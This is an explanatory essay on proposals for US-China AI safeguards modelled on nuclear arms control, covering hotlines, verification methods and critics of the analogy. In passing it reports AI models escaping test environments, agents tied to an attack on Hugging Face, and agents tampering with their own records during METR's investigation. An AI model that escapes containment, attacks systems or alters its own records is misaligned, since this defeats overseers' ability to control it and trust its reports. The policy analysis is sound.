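In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for keeping AI from setting off a war between the United States and China. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* lists their main proposals: humans should keep sole authority over AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, both governments should agree on what "meaningful human control" means, and a military hotline should deal with AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

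None of this requires an inspectorate. Each side would rely on the other's word, and a government might not know what to say when the other called on the hotline. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the experts describe a crisis in which Washington or Beijing has only minutes to decide whether the other attacked. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the two countries' existing military hotline is much use either, since Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023.

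The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that the weekend talks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington covered a proposal to warn each other of dangerous incidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has the offices or procedures needed to develop an agreement and carry it out. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry also handles AI, while in Washington several agencies share the job.

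Earlier talks between the US and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania was responsible for the Chinese side. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts this time. They also want the talks to remain a modest exchange of good practice, without negotiating anything like an arms control treaty.

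*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has twelve authors, several of them Chinese. It discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, using oversight, proofs or infrastructure, and how the two countries might develop verification methods that both trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. Joint work of this kind could also produce specialists in both countries who understand the other side's methods, as work between Britain and Norway did for warheads.

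### Critics of the comparison

Panda and Chris LaRoche argued in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 that nuclear control is a poor template for AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary, gives their reasons. Inspectors can track nuclear material, but anyone can copy and adapt a model. Governments designed and built nuclear weapons, while companies with strong commercial motives build AI. AI has also had no disaster like Hiroshima to turn a theoretical fear into political pressure. The models that escaped from test environments in 2026 worried Washington, but they caused no large-scale damage and had little to do with most people's lives.

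Supporters would count chips instead of models, which helps only until somebody steals or publishes a model's weights. Private ownership of AI developers is a weaker objection, because companies run many of the plants that the IAEA and the OPCW inspect, although both agencies rely on governments to make the companies cooperate. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, and China sees many American controls as a way to preserve American dominance.

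The objection about Hiroshima may overstate how large a shock is needed. Iraq never exploded a bomb, yet the discovery of its programme in 1991 led to the Additional Protocol six years later. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave investigators access within weeks, and the promise of embedded evaluators followed in September. So far these are voluntary steps by companies, and a government that wanted binding rules would need support that continues after the news coverage fades.

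Panda and LaRoche also think that people overrate the nuclear system. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway. This history is strong evidence against crediting inspectors with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence against their ability to detect violations, since they caught North Korea's false declaration years before it tested a bomb. In the newsletter with McKeon, Panda calls verification one of the areas where the nuclear comparison offers useful guidance. He and McKeon add that politics has always been the main obstacle, and they want the technical work done before an agreement seems likely.

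AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the nuclear comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. It argues that the comparison leads people to expect too much control over the spread of models, and to think too much about weapons and too little about the economy. Krawec answers that critics usually reject the IAEA as a whole. Several of its tools, such as the public database, do not depend on measuring nuclear material, so they may be useful even if the organisation is a bad model for AI governance.

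Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, begins with the failed 1963 negotiations over the number of nuclear test inspections. He warns that each gain in assurance may expose more secrets, and uses declared training runs as a test case. In the 1967 warhead exercise, the inspectors' accuracy rose along with the number of secrets they could learn, which supports his warning. Supporters reply that mathematics can weaken this link. Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes computing techniques that protect private data much as the zero-knowledge proofs protect warhead secrets, and *Verification for International AI Governance* would use them in its jointly verified data centre.

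These proofs work for questions that both sides have agreed on in advance, such as whether a run stayed below a compute limit. METR's investigators needed freedom to look around at OpenAI, because they could not have listed in advance everything they found, such as agents tampering with their own records. An embedded evaluator would have the same freedom, and the company would reveal far more to her than it would through a cryptographic proof. Daley's warning therefore applies most strongly to inspections that could discover a new danger.

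Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban would be technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and the ease with which people can build AI into other systems. *Verification for International AI Governance* partly supports his view, describing severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. But few supporters of such an agency want to monitor every device. Most of their plans cover large data centres and a small number of developers, so the number of users matters much less and secrecy remains the main difficulty.
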